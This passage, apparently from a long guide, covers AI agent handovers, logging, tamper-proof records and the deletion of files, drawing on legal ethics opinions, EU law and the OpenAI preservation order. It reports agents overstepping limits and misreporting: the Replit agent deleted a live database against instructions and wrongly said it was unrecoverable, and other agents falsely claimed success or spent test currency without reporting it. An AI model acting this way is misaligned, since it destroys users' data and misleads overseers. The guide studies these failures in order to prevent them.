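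An agent therefore has to answer its successor's questions before anyone asks them. Opinion 520 doesn't require lawyers to write anything, which makes sense for busy people who no longer work for the client. But an agent can write a page in seconds, so it mostly lacks that excuse. The exclusion for information available elsewhere still makes sense. The agent shouldn't copy the whole spreadsheet into the record, because the bookkeeper has to read whatever it writes.

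*Handoff Debt* (2026), by Dipesh KC and Anjila Budathoki, uses the term "handoff debt" for the extra work a successor has to do because the predecessor passed on too little information. The successor may have to open the same files again, repeat checks or guess what the predecessor meant to do.

The agent may crash before it can write a final handover note, so it should start the record when it starts the task and update it as it works. For example, it should record that it is about to submit a payment batch, then record the confirmation when it arrives. If it crashes in between, its successor will find the first entry without the second and know that the batch may have been submitted. Databases use the same technique, called write-ahead logging, to recover from power cuts.

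### What goes into the record

A handover record needs six fields:

| Field | What the successor learns from it |
|---|---|
| Done | Which steps are complete, and how anyone can tell |
| Not done | Which steps remain |
| Unknown | Which steps may or may not have happened, and how to find out |
| Constraints still binding | What nobody may do yet, and who can change that |
| Decisions and reasons | Which choices the agent made that the files don't explain |
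| Next permitted steps | What the successor can safely do now |

#### Done and not done

*Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example close to the invoice case. A user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send the receipt. The agent picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice, and the payment succeeds. A second model takes over before the receipt has gone out. If the second model starts again, it pays the invoice a second time. If it sees the payment and concludes the job is finished, nobody gets the receipt. It also can't switch to a different invoice, because the user has already agreed to this one.

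In their solution, software draws up a fixed list of what has happened and what remains before the second model proposes anything. For completed actions, the software relies on receipts from the tools. The second model then has to plan all the remaining work, and the software compares the plan with the list before letting the model change anything. The software accepts the task as complete only if new receipts show that every item was done.

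The researchers tested this on five benchmarks, including customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A cheaper model, GPT-5.4-mini, began the tasks, and GPT-5.5 took over partway through.

| How the second model took over | Average score |
|---|---|
| It simply continued | 58.9% |
| It also received the list | 62.1% |
| It also had to plan all the remaining work | 65.4% |
| The software also checked the plan and the results | 70.8% |

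GPT-5.5 scored 69.6% when it did the tasks alone, at about three times the cost of the full method. The list alone produced only about a quarter of the improvement over simply continuing. So a handover record is more useful if something makes the successor account for every item in it, and an operator who only files the record should expect little benefit.

The list can also be incomplete. In an audit, the software identified 62 of the 68 changes that the tasks still required. The conversation implied the other six without naming the thing to be changed. Later checks caught four of these, but in the other two cases the system declared the task complete while work remained. The study covers only one handover per task, all in benchmarks. The method also doesn't cover information the agent is supposed to give someone in conversation. If the invoice agent had promised a supplier an answer by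 Friday, the agent would have to write that down itself.

#### Unknown

The invoice agent submitted a batch of payments and received no confirmation. According to *RetryBench* (2026), when a tool doesn't answer in time, the request may have failed before it did anything, may still be running, or may have succeeded without the result being visible yet. The agent can't tell which happened from the missing confirmation alone, so it can't honestly record the batch as "done" or "not done".

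| What the agent writes | If the batch failed | If the batch went through |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Suppliers go unpaid and nobody checks | Nothing goes wrong, by luck |
| Not done | The successor sends it again, which is right | The successor sends it again and suppliers get paid twice |
| Unknown | The successor checks, then sends it again | The successor checks and leaves it alone |

A blank is no better than a wrong entry, because most readers will take a missing batch to mean that there isn't one.

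Paying twice is a danger. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) includes a task in which an agent records an invoice while its tools malfunction. As the researchers raised the level of faults, agents that simply retried after an error created duplicates in 32%, 52% and 76% of runs, compared with 0%, 16% and 20% for agents that first checked whether the action had already happened.

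Whether a retry causes a duplicate also depends on the system receiving it. *UndoBench* (2026) withheld the confirmation after an action had succeeded. Retrying without checking caused a duplicate in 60% of trials of one payment task and 35% of another. In five tasks whose systems had no protection against repeats, it caused a duplicate in all 400 trials. In another task, the database refused a second copy of the same change, and there were no duplicates.

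Some payment systems offer similar protection through an idempotency key, a label the sender attaches to a request so that the system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. (It isn't a secret, unlike the key the invoice agent copied into a script.) This works only if the successor reuses the label. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) cites an earlier study, Rubicon, in which agents made up a new label in 29 of 66 recoveries. So the invoice agent should write down the exact label and, if it knows, when the label expires.

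An entry under "unknown" also needs the time of the last check and a way to settle the question. One check may not be enough, because a payment that is still running may not show up yet. In all of these experiments, the researchers created the faults on purpose. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* found no earlier work that sampled natural failures and assessed the harm done by recovering from them. The percentages therefore show much about how a careless successor handles a missing confirmation, but little about how often confirmations go missing in real offices.

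#### Constraints still binding

A successor can know about a problem and still not realise that the problem requires it to stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a company wants to send a document to an outsider, which requires approval from a security review. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing. The handover note mentions this but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent reads the note, acknowledges the missing approval and tries to send the document anyway.

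The researchers ran 1,296 trials of this kind with six model configurations. In every trial, the reviewer had spotted the problem. They varied how the note was written and gave it to an agent that couldn't see the company's full policy. When the note kept the restriction intact, the agent never took the forbidden action. When the note left an unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with, the restriction was weakened in 76.7% of notes, and the agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of trials. Notes that summarised the work through several steps weakened the restriction 97.2% of the time, but led to the forbidden action in only 31.9% of trials.

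They also took 64 damaged notes and repaired them by adding four pieces of information:

- that the action must not go ahead
- what has to happen first
- who can decide that it has happened
- what to do in the meantime

The next agent took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time without the repair and 0% of the time with it. The explicit instruction to stop mattered most. In a related test, adding only that instruction also brought the rate to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left it at 73.4%.

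The tasks were artificial, with a short list of possible actions, and the researchers deliberately introduced the pressures that weaken a note, so these rates can't be used to estimate how often real handovers go wrong. The researchers also had the second agent treat the note as authoritative and not let anything phrased as a caveat stop it. Telling it to check for authorisation cut forbidden actions to 1.6%, even with the damaged notes. An operator should probably both keep warnings in the notes and tell successors to check for authorisation, since one successor may obey a warning but leave it out of the note for the next.

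The invoice agent has no authority to forbid the company from paying invoice 340, but if it only suggests a second look, the next agent may treat the suggestion as optional. It can avoid this problem by citing a rule the company made. For example, if the company's instructions allow payment only after two managers have approved an invoice, the agent can write that it is unclear whether two managers approved invoice 340, so no agent may pay it until a person has settled the matter. The company can still overrule this, but somebody will then have made the decision knowingly.

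#### Decisions, reasons and next steps

The new lawyer in the business sale could see that the contract left out certain terms, but not whether somebody had left them out on purpose. A successor has the same trouble with an agent's spreadsheet. Suppose the invoice agent treated differences of less than $2 as matches because the company's bank rounds foreign payments. A bookkeeper who doesn't know this may spend a morning correcting differences that aren't errors. One sentence in the record explaining this prevents the mistake, and if it names the bank statement that shows the rounding, the bookkeeper can check the reason without trusting the agent.

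A capable successor might not need a list of the next permitted steps, since it should be able to work them out. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. They gave two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, 29 simulated situations in which a tool had returned an unclear result or part of the work was already complete. Each model went through every situation twice, once with only the evidence about what had happened and once with a recommended next step from a planning program as well. A filter blocked unsafe actions both times.

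In 30 of 58 attempts with the recommendation, the models completed the task safely and could show that they had, compared with 9 of 58 without it. They wrongly claimed to have finished 76 times with the recommendation and 218 times without it. The recommendation made no overall difference in 11 of the 19 types of task.

The planning program had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had given it a list of every way each tool might behave. Stronger models might also need less help. In a separate test, a simple set of fixed rules completed 28 of 37 cases, the same number as the planner, so the planning may not have been necessary. That is encouraging for handover records, because "look up the batch before you do anything with it" is also a simple rule.

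The program worked out its advice again at each step, but an agent that has stopped can't update what it wrote, so it should attach a condition to any step that might become unsafe. For example, "Send the batch again only if the payment system shows that the first attempt failed" stays correct for longer than "Send the batch again", which could be dangerous by the next morning.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest what a practical handover should contain. Their list is close to the six fields but adds the resources already used, which is useful if the successor has to work within the same budget or deadline.

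### When the record is wrong

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored because the agent had destroyed every earlier version, according to a post by Lemkin that the AI Incident Database quotes. Lemkin tried restoring an earlier version anyway and got the data back, Fortune (2025) reports.

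SaaStr describes the agent's claim that the data couldn't be recovered as deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Replit's published documentation, which The Stack quotes, described the restore function as covering database changes. The agent may simply have known of no way to recover the data and reported that there wasn't one. In a handover record, the deletion would belong under "done" and the chance of recovery under "unknown". Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge such claims. Replit has since given the agent access to the documentation and separated test databases from live ones.

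Much newer models still misreport the state they leave behind. In one test in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), the researchers simulated a timeout while Claude Opus 5.5 was publishing a software announcement. The model posted the announcement to LinkedIn twice and reported the task as completed. That is only one run, but *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), by Laksh Advani, studied the problem more systematically on a benchmark of everyday app tasks. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures involved an agent claiming success when the state of the apps showed otherwise. That figure is a share of failures, not of all tasks.

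Having another model judge from the log whether the task succeeded is of limited help. Advani found that such judges tend to treat a long, complicated series of actions as evidence of success.

The agent software can instead fill in much of "done" from receipts, as in the method Deng and colleagues tested, and leave the agent to explain its decisions and doubts. The successor should still check a few entries against the systems themselves before relying on them, starting with any where a mistake would cause serious problems.

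### Errors that come to light later

Suppose the bookkeeper discovers a month later that the agent matched invoice 212 to the wrong order. The company paid for goods that never arrived.

A lawyer who had since left wouldn't have to say anything, because Opinion 481 protects only current clients. It covers material errors, those reasonably likely to harm the client or that would reasonably make the client consider leaving. ABA Journal's *Lawyers must inform current clients when they make material errors* explains the committee's reasoning that the drafters of Rule 1.4 would have mentioned former clients if they had meant to include them. This argument is about the rule's wording and doesn't suggest that clients are better off not knowing. A McGuireWoods summary of the opinion notes that lawyers may have good business reasons to tell a former client anyway if there is still time to limit the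 damage.

Because the instance is gone, the duty has to fall on whoever discovers the mistake. This is easy to apply to the bookkeeper, who now works for the company and whose job includes dealing with errors in the invoices. The same applies to an agent that has taken over the work.

The operator might also find the mistake, perhaps while reviewing old logs. If the operator is a bookkeeping service, the company is probably still its customer. Opinion 481 treats some clients as current between jobs, if they hire the lawyer from time to time and reasonably expect the lawyer to be available when they next need one. A company that sends its invoices to the same service every month fits that description. The end of one agent's run therefore doesn't excuse the service from disclosing the mistake, as the end of a representation might excuse a lawyer.

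A developer is in a harder position because it may learn that one of its models regularly misreads a certain kind of invoice but not know whose invoices the model has handled. It can tell the operators, who can search their own records.

The excuse fits best when the company has left the service altogether. Even then, the service should report a material error if the company can do something about it, such as reclaiming the money, because a company that has left is less likely to find the mistake by itself. The service needn't go back over every old job, which should ease the concern that it would be responsible for old work forever. It only has to report the errors it finds, and it can ignore those too small to matter.

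Whoever finds the error should add a dated correction to the handover record and leave the original entry in place, so later readers can see what the company believed when it paid. They should also tell a person directly, because hardly anyone rereads the handover record of an old job.

### The record for the invoices

If the agent switched off the nightly job before stopping, its record could look like this. The times, names and amounts are invented.

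| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Done | I matched invoices 1 to 339 with orders and payments. The results are in the draft spreadsheet. I did not check the signatures on all of them. I switched off the nightly job at 16:20, and the scheduler confirmed it. |
| Not done | I started invoice 340 but recorded no result. I have not opened 341 to 500. I copied a key into the script "match_orders" and have not removed it. |
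| Unknown | I submitted payment batch B-17 at 16:05 with the idempotency key INV-B17. At 16:22 there was still no confirmation. It may have failed, be in progress or have gone through. The payment system's batch history should show which. I also do not know whether the approvals on invoice 340 are genuine. |
| Constraints still binding | Do not pay invoice 340. Company rules require approval from two managers, and the signatures look different from the same managers' signatures on other invoices. Someone with authority over payments who did not approve this invoice has to decide whether the approvals are valid. Until then, leave it unpaid. |
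| Decisions and reasons | I treated differences of less than $2 as matches because the bank rounds foreign payments (see the March statement). This affects 12 invoices, marked in column F. I matched three invoices from Harlow Ltd to orders under its old name, Harlow & Sons. The supplier's letter about the change is in the same folder. |
| Next permitted steps | Look up batch B-17 first. Send it again only if the system shows that it failed and a person agrees, and use the same idempotency key. You can continue matching from invoice 341, but check the signatures before you pay anything. Ask a person to arrange the review of invoice 340. |

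The batch needs a person's agreement even if it has failed, because the agent submitted it before it had any doubts about signatures. If one set of approvals is suspect, the company may want to check the batch's invoices before paying them.

The record gives the location of the copied key but not the key itself, since anyone who can open the folder can read the record. It leaves out the staff salaries because nobody needs them to match an invoice.

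## Returning files, keeping logs and deleting copies

Besides the handover record, the invoice agent leaves behind material that it didn't prepare for anyone: a draft spreadsheet, a script, working notes, copies of files it opened, and the log that the agent software made. Somebody has to return each of these to the company, keep it as evidence or destroy it.

Copies of the same document may need different treatment. If the agent copied a list of staff salaries into its temporary folder, the company needs the original but probably not the copy. The log may contain another copy, because the agent software recorded what the agent read.

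The company decides what it gets back, since it owns the files or has paid for them. The law, and occasionally a judge, determines what must be kept. Nobody can undo a deletion, so it should come last, on the company's instruction, after someone has checked that no law or court order protects the copy. The agent decides very little, but it can list what exists and where, and follow rules the operator set before the task began.

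### What a lawyer has to return

Rule 1.16(d) doesn't specify which papers a client is entitled to. ABA Formal Opinion 471, from July 2015, addresses this with an example in which a municipality asks its lawyer of ten years to send every file, open or closed, to its new lawyer.

States disagree about what a client's former lawyer has to send, as ABA Journal's *Which materials do lawyers have to turn over to ex-clients* explains. Most states that have considered the question follow the "entire file" approach, under which the client gets everything unless the lawyer can show that an exception applies. A minority follow the "end product" approach, under which the client gets the finished work but not what the lawyer wrote for their own use while producing it.

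| Papers | Entire file | End product |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that the client supplied | Client gets them | Client gets them |
| Court filings, contracts, letters written for the client | Client gets them | Client gets them |
| Drafts, notes, legal research | Client gets them | Lawyer may normally keep them |
| The lawyer's assessment of the client, internal messages about staffing | Lawyer can usually keep them | Lawyer may normally keep them |

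The law firm Goldberg Segalla lists two other common exceptions to the entire-file approach, one for papers whose release would breach a duty of secrecy and one for papers whose release could endanger someone.

The ABA's committee chose the end-product approach, as it had in 1977. Keith Swisher, an Arizona lawyer who represents other lawyers in ethics matters, objected that clients would have to show they need documents they usually haven't seen. Withholding papers also makes it harder for clients to find out whether the lawyer made a mistake. Peter Joy, who teaches legal ethics at Washington University, thought clients who had paid for all the work should get all of it, and was surprised that the committee didn't explain why it rejected the majority view.

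Swisher did praise the exception for work that ends midway. If a filing deadline is imminent, the lawyer must hand over the latest draft and its supporting research. ABA Journal reports that the lawyer must also hand over anything else the client would probably be harmed by not having. With a contract, the client has only the draft until someone signs, after which the drafts are mostly redundant.

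An agent that withdraws, crashes or is dismissed has by definition stopped midway. The two approaches therefore differ much less for the invoice agent than they would if it had matched all 500 invoices. The company needs the half-finished spreadsheet under either approach. Having seen parts of it earlier in a chat window is no substitute for having the file, and according to Spahn, a lawyer who has already supplied materials may still have to surrender them at the end.

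The company also needs a version it can work on. The North Carolina State Bar's *Proposed 2026 Formal Ethics Opinion 3* (2026) would let a lawyer refuse to give the editable file of a will to a client who already has the signed copy. If there were only a draft, the lawyer could supply it as a PDF. This is reasonable for a will, but a PDF of the invoice agent's spreadsheet would hide the formulas that show how it matched each invoice, and the successor would have to rebuild them.

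### Papers that lawyers hold back

*Surrendering Client Files Upon Termination of Representation* (Bupp-Habuda, 2006) describes a firm in the District of Columbia that gave a former client's receiver, the person appointed to take over its affairs, everything except a small folder of handwritten notes and internal strategy memos. The District follows the entire-file approach, so if the client had paid for the work, the firm had no basis for keeping the folder. Even if a lawyer's notes are protected from the other side in a lawsuit, the lawyer can't use that protection to withhold them from the client.

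Lawyers have an obvious reason to resist handing over the internal memos that a wronged client would most like to read. Bupp-Habuda quotes a warning to law firms that nearly every malpractice case turns up damaging memos, and that the worst criticise clients or speculate about the firm's own liability.

A lawyer may also hold papers back because the client hasn't paid. In many places, lawyers have traditionally had a retaining lien, a right to keep a client's papers until the client pays the bill. The last sentence of Rule 1.16(d) allows for this. An ethics opinion from the Virginia State Bar noted that this permission is in tension with the duty to protect the former client, so it can be unethical for a lawyer to use a lawful lien.

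The District of Columbia has narrowed the lien to the part of the lawyer's own work product that the client hasn't paid for. Even then, the lawyer can't withhold that work if the client has become unable to pay, or if withholding it would create a significant risk of irreparable harm.

An agent doesn't charge fees, but the bookkeeping service that runs it does. Software companies commonly lock an account when the customer stops paying, which works like a lien on everything inside, including the invoices the customer uploaded. By the District's standard, the service could hold back at most the unpaid part of the spreadsheet and would have to release the company's own documents. It also shouldn't withhold the warning about the pending payments to get paid, because the company could lose far more than it owes before the billing dispute ends.

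### Scripts, notes and hidden reasoning

An agent's script is harder to classify than its spreadsheet. If the agent wrote "match_orders" for this job, the company should get it, because the successor may need it to reproduce the first 339 matches. Somebody should remove the copied key before handing it over. If the script is a general tool that the bookkeeping service uses for all its customers, the company has a weaker claim to it but still needs to know what rules the script applied.

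Working notes mostly matter for the choices they explain, such as the $2 tolerance, and a good handover record already covers those choices. The agent should send the rest of the notes if the company asks, since doing so takes little effort and the successor may see something in them that the agent did not think worth reporting.

The text in which a model reasons before it replies is harder to return, because the operator may never have had it. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of this reasoning since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and some other developers do the same.

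Joy's argument about payment applies well to a model's reasoning. Developers generally charge for it as output, even when they don't show it. In the District of Columbia, a note becomes the client's property as soon as the lawyer bills for it or puts it in the client's file. By that standard, the operator has bought the reasoning and should be able to read it.

Developers have reasons to refuse to give customers an agent's full reasoning. Competitors could use the text to train their own models. A developer that expects customers to read the reasoning may also start training the model to make it presentable, and the model might then learn to leave out whatever would have alarmed them. Disclosure could also harm people at the customer's company. The invoice agent may have considered four employees as possible forgers before concluding that it couldn't tell who was responsible, and at least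 three of them are probably innocent. Lawyers can often withhold their private assessments of a client for a similar reason.

A model's reasoning can misrepresent why the model did something, but it can also contain doubts that the model's messages leave out, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning is therefore more useful for investigating the agent than for finishing the invoices, so it makes sense to keep it and give an investigator the relevant parts, but not to send it to the company routinely.

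If only the developer has the text, the operator should find out before the task how long the developer will keep it. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), after 30 days the company normally removes inputs and outputs from the logs of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. If the reasoning is deleted on the same schedule, an operator who discovers a problem in the second month will be too late to get it.

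### What a log has to contain

The handover record is the agent's own account of the task. Other people use the log to check that account, so the log must contain enough detail to show when the account is wrong.

| What the agent software records | What someone can find out later |
|---|---|
| The time of each step | Whether the agent submitted the payment batch before it opened invoice 340 |
| The model version and the instructions in force | Whether the agent broke a rule or nobody gave it one |
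| Each tool call in full, and the reply | What the agent asked the payment system to do, and what the system did |
| The account or credential used | Whose permissions the agent was using |
| Each human approval, with its exact scope | Whether a manager approved this batch or only the general plan |
| A fingerprint of each file that the agent read | Whether someone has changed the file since |
| How the run ended | Whether the agent withdrew, crashed or was dismissed |

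The fingerprint in the table is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character of the file produces a different hash. If somebody replaces the approvals on invoice 340 after the agent stops, the hash in the log will no longer match the file. The mismatch doesn't show who replaced them or what the old ones looked like, so the software should also save a copy of any document that caused the agent to stop.

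The agent should also log missing replies. An entry for the payment batch with nothing after it could mean that the payment system never answered, or that the agent crashed before recording the answer. Adding "No confirmation by 16:22" rules out the second explanation.

European law is less specific. *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works, throughout the system's lifetime. Those responsible for the systems mostly have to work out which events are relevant, because the article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and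 the people who verified the result.

### Why the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log

OpenAI was able to discover the unreported test-currency spending after three months because it still had records of the model's activity. If the model had been able to edit those records, OpenAI might have found nothing. An agent could also destroy a log without meaning to hide anything, for example by deleting files it thought were temporary.

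Article 12 doesn't explicitly require logs to be protected from tampering, but the basic technique is simple. The agent software itself writes one entry before it passes on a tool call and another when the reply arrives. It sends the entries to storage that accepts additions but no changes, and that the agent's credentials can't open. The manager who assigned the task shouldn't have permission to delete entries either, since the manager may be the one falsifying the log.

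The software can also make later changes detectable by linking the entries in a hash chain. If *e*ₙ is the text of entry number *n* and H is the function that computes hashes, the software stores with each entry the value

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it. If someone alters entry 50, the stored *h*₅₀ no longer matches. Correcting it makes *h*₅₁ wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the hashes, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The operator can guard against both by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as the company's auditor. The auditor learns nothing about the log's contents but can check whether the log still produces the same hash.

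A chain of log entries can't restore an altered entry or correct a false one. If the payment system wrongly reported success, the log will preserve the error.

A log that nobody can edit should not contain secrets. If the agent opened a salary list, or a script with a key in it, the contents may now be stored there permanently. The agent software therefore has to filter out secrets before it writes each entry, for example by replacing a key with "[key removed]". The filter will sometimes miss one, so the log also needs an expiry date.

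### How long European law requires logs to last

Two articles of the AI Act set a minimum period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems. Article 19 covers providers, the companies that put such a system on the market or into service under their own name. Article 26(6) covers deployers, the organisations that use one, which in the invoice case would mean whoever operates the agent. Both must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives a minimum of six months for deployers, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

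High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives recruitment, credit checks, education, law enforcement and border control as examples. The other high-risk systems are safety components in regulated products, or AI systems that are such products themselves. Annex III doesn't list invoice matching, so these rules probably don't cover the invoice agent. They probably would if the company also used it to monitor and evaluate its accounts staff.

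None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus (official text on EUR-Lex), moved the date to 2 December 2027. For regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The reasons given are that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The delay may be useful. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

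Six months is also a reasonable starting point for an agent the rules don't cover. It would have been long enough to find the test-currency spending, but 30 days would not. Six months may still be too short for an agent that makes payments, because a forgery can easily go unnoticed until the annual audit.

### Deleting when the service ends

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, instead limits how long personal data may be kept. It distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a bookkeeping service runs the invoice agent, the company is usually the controller and the service is the processor.

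Article 28(3)(g) requires their contract to oblige the service to delete or return all the personal data, whichever the company chooses, once it stops working for the company. The service must also delete any remaining copies, unless EU or national law requires it to store them. If the service passed the data to a model developer, its contract with the developer must normally include the same obligation.

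An outside processor's duty to return or delete personal data starts when the service ends, which may be years after a particular agent stopped. If an agent sends a company's invoices every month and one run fails at invoice 340, the service hasn't ended. Until it does, a more general rule applies, that nobody may keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. The general rule also applies if the company runs the agent itself, because no outside processor then holds data to return.

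Read literally, the GDPR and the AI Act each make an exception for the other. The AI Act's six-month retention period applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's duty to delete applies unless another law requires storage. A cautious operator can usually satisfy both by keeping the log for the required period with as little personal data in it as possible. For the invoice agent, the log might show that it opened the salary list but leave out the salaries.

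The GDPR's exception covers only storage that EU or member state law requires, so it doesn't cover storage ordered by an American judge. In 2025, an American judge issued a very broad order to retain data.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's output

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI models. One question in the case is whether ChatGPT reproduces those articles, and the best evidence is what ChatGPT has written for its users. OpenAI was routinely deleting some of that evidence. For example, when users deleted a chat, OpenAI normally erased it from its systems within 30 days.

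On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The programmer Simon Willison noted that this included supposedly temporary chats and what paying customers received through the API. According to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, by the Duane Morris lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, it also covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to have erased. The judge considered it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate. The court could narrow the order later, but it could not recover evidence that OpenAI deleted in the meantime. OpenAI asked for a change a few days later, and the judge refused.

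OpenAI objected that the demand was far too broad, rested on speculation, and required it to break its promises to its users. The users had no part in the lawsuit, and many had deleted their chats because they didn't want anyone to keep them. OpenAI appealed but complied in the meantime, moving the data to a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

The judge clarified on 27 May that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The order also had no effect on businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their data. Users of the free version who pressed "delete" therefore had less protection than businesses with either arrangement.

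The two sides eventually negotiated an end to OpenAI's duty to save new data. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, lifted that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving output for accounts linked to several dozen listed website domains, wherever the users were.

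In July 2026 the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding its ability to search its data. They also accused it of destroying millions of chat histories (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*) and complained that the data it did hand over was unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (AsiaOne, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*) and again presented the issue as one of user privacy. In August it denied violating the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

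Whoever is right, the case shows that an operator can't promise customers unconditional deletion, since a court may forbid it. OpenAI's own policy has an exception for legal requirements. An operator should also be able to separate one customer's records from another's. Otherwise, a court order to keep some customers' records will force it to stop deleting everyone's.

### Reconciling the duties

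An operator has several ways to keep evidence without keeping everything forever, and each of them costs something.

| Method | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | The operator moves records to a separate system that only a few named people can open | The data still exists, so thieves can steal it and courts can demand it |
| Fixed retention period | Software deletes each record on a set date | Evidence of problems discovered later is gone |
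| Legal hold | Someone suspends deletion for records relevant to a dispute | It depends on a person noticing in time, and people forget to lift it |
| Recording less | Software filters out secrets and personal details before it writes the log | Nobody can recover a detail that turns out to matter |
| A separate encryption key for each task | The operator destroys the key, which makes every copy unreadable, including backups | Losing the key by accident destroys the evidence |

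Sealing records also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will never see them. In October 2025 OpenAI told users it wouldn't give the stored data to anyone "at this time". The following March, the judge ordered it to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing articles and may not have come from the sealed system. Crane-Newman notes that the judge had earlier required any information exchanged to be anonymised, which reduces the harm to users but doesn't give them back the choice.

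A legal hold can begin before a judge orders one. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it fails to do so and the lost records can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the damage. It can impose much harsher penalties if the party meant to deprive the other side of the records. The agreement that ended the OpenAI order expressly left this rule in place.

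Maatman and colleagues recommend limiting a hold by period, region or group of users. This works only if the software can select records that way. An agent's log is easier to divide than a chat service's if the operator labels every entry with the customer and task from the start. A hold for the invoice case could then cover one run of one agent and leave every other customer's deletion dates unchanged.

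The methods work best together. An operator could filter the log as the software writes it, delete it after a year by default, and move it to sealed storage if someone places a hold. A bookkeeping service that deals with hundreds of small companies may find this too expensive to build. In that case the retention period matters most, because it works even when nobody is paying attention.

### Sorting the invoice agent's records

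The company might sue a supplier, dismiss an employee or go to the police over the suspected forgery, so it should place a hold on all records connected with invoice 340 before anyone deletes files.

| Record | What should happen to it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Draft spreadsheet | Return it in editable form | The company |
| Script "match_orders" | Return it without the key, after saving the original for the investigation | The company |
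| Handover record | Return it and keep a copy with the log | The company and the operator |
| Working notes | Return them on request and keep a copy during the hold | The company |
| Copy of invoice 340 and its approvals | Keep it in sealed storage | Whoever is responsible for the hold |
| Log | Keep it until the hold ends and the retention period has passed | The operator, within the law and its contract |
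| Recorded reasoning | Keep it in sealed storage, if the operator can get it | The operator or the developer |
| Copy of the salary list | Destroy it, once someone confirms that the investigation doesn't need it | The company |
| Copies of other invoices | Destroy them after checking that the originals are intact | The company |

The table omits the access token and the key because returning or deleting a copy of a secret doesn't stop the secret from working.

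The agent would normally delete its own temporary copies before stopping. Here it should keep them, because it doesn't know which ones an investigator will want, and deleting files after reporting a possible fraud will look suspicious. If it already has permission, it can move the salary list to a folder that fewer people can open and note the new location in the handover record.

The manager may also tell the agent to delete its working files before it goes. The data belongs to the company, and a manager who may have forged the approvals shouldn't decide whether to delete it, even though the request would ordinarily be sensible. Lawyers, likewise, may not unlawfully destroy potential evidence, whoever asks them to. The agent should reply that it is leaving the files connected with invoice 340 in place, and that someone who didn't approve the invoice can decide what to do with them. An operator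 can prevent this dispute by not letting the agent delete anything outside its temporary folder.

When the hold ends, whoever deletes the copies should first check that the company can open the returned files. They should then record which copies they deleted, when and on whose instruction, but not what the copies contained. Without that record, a gap in the files could look like a cover-up a year later.

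If the company leaves the bookkeeping service, the service may want to keep the log to defend itself in case the company later blames the agent for a wrong payment. Article 28(3)(g) of the GDPR has no explicit exception for this. When they sign the contract, the two can agree that the service will keep a sealed copy until a set date, though the company may not like the service holding its data after it has left. Alternatively, the service can return the whole log and keep only the last hash in the chain. It then holds nothing readable about the company's staff, but can still check whether anyone has changed the log if the company produces it in a dispute. However, the service can no longer consult the log unless the company or a court lets it.

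## Handing back credentials and ending access

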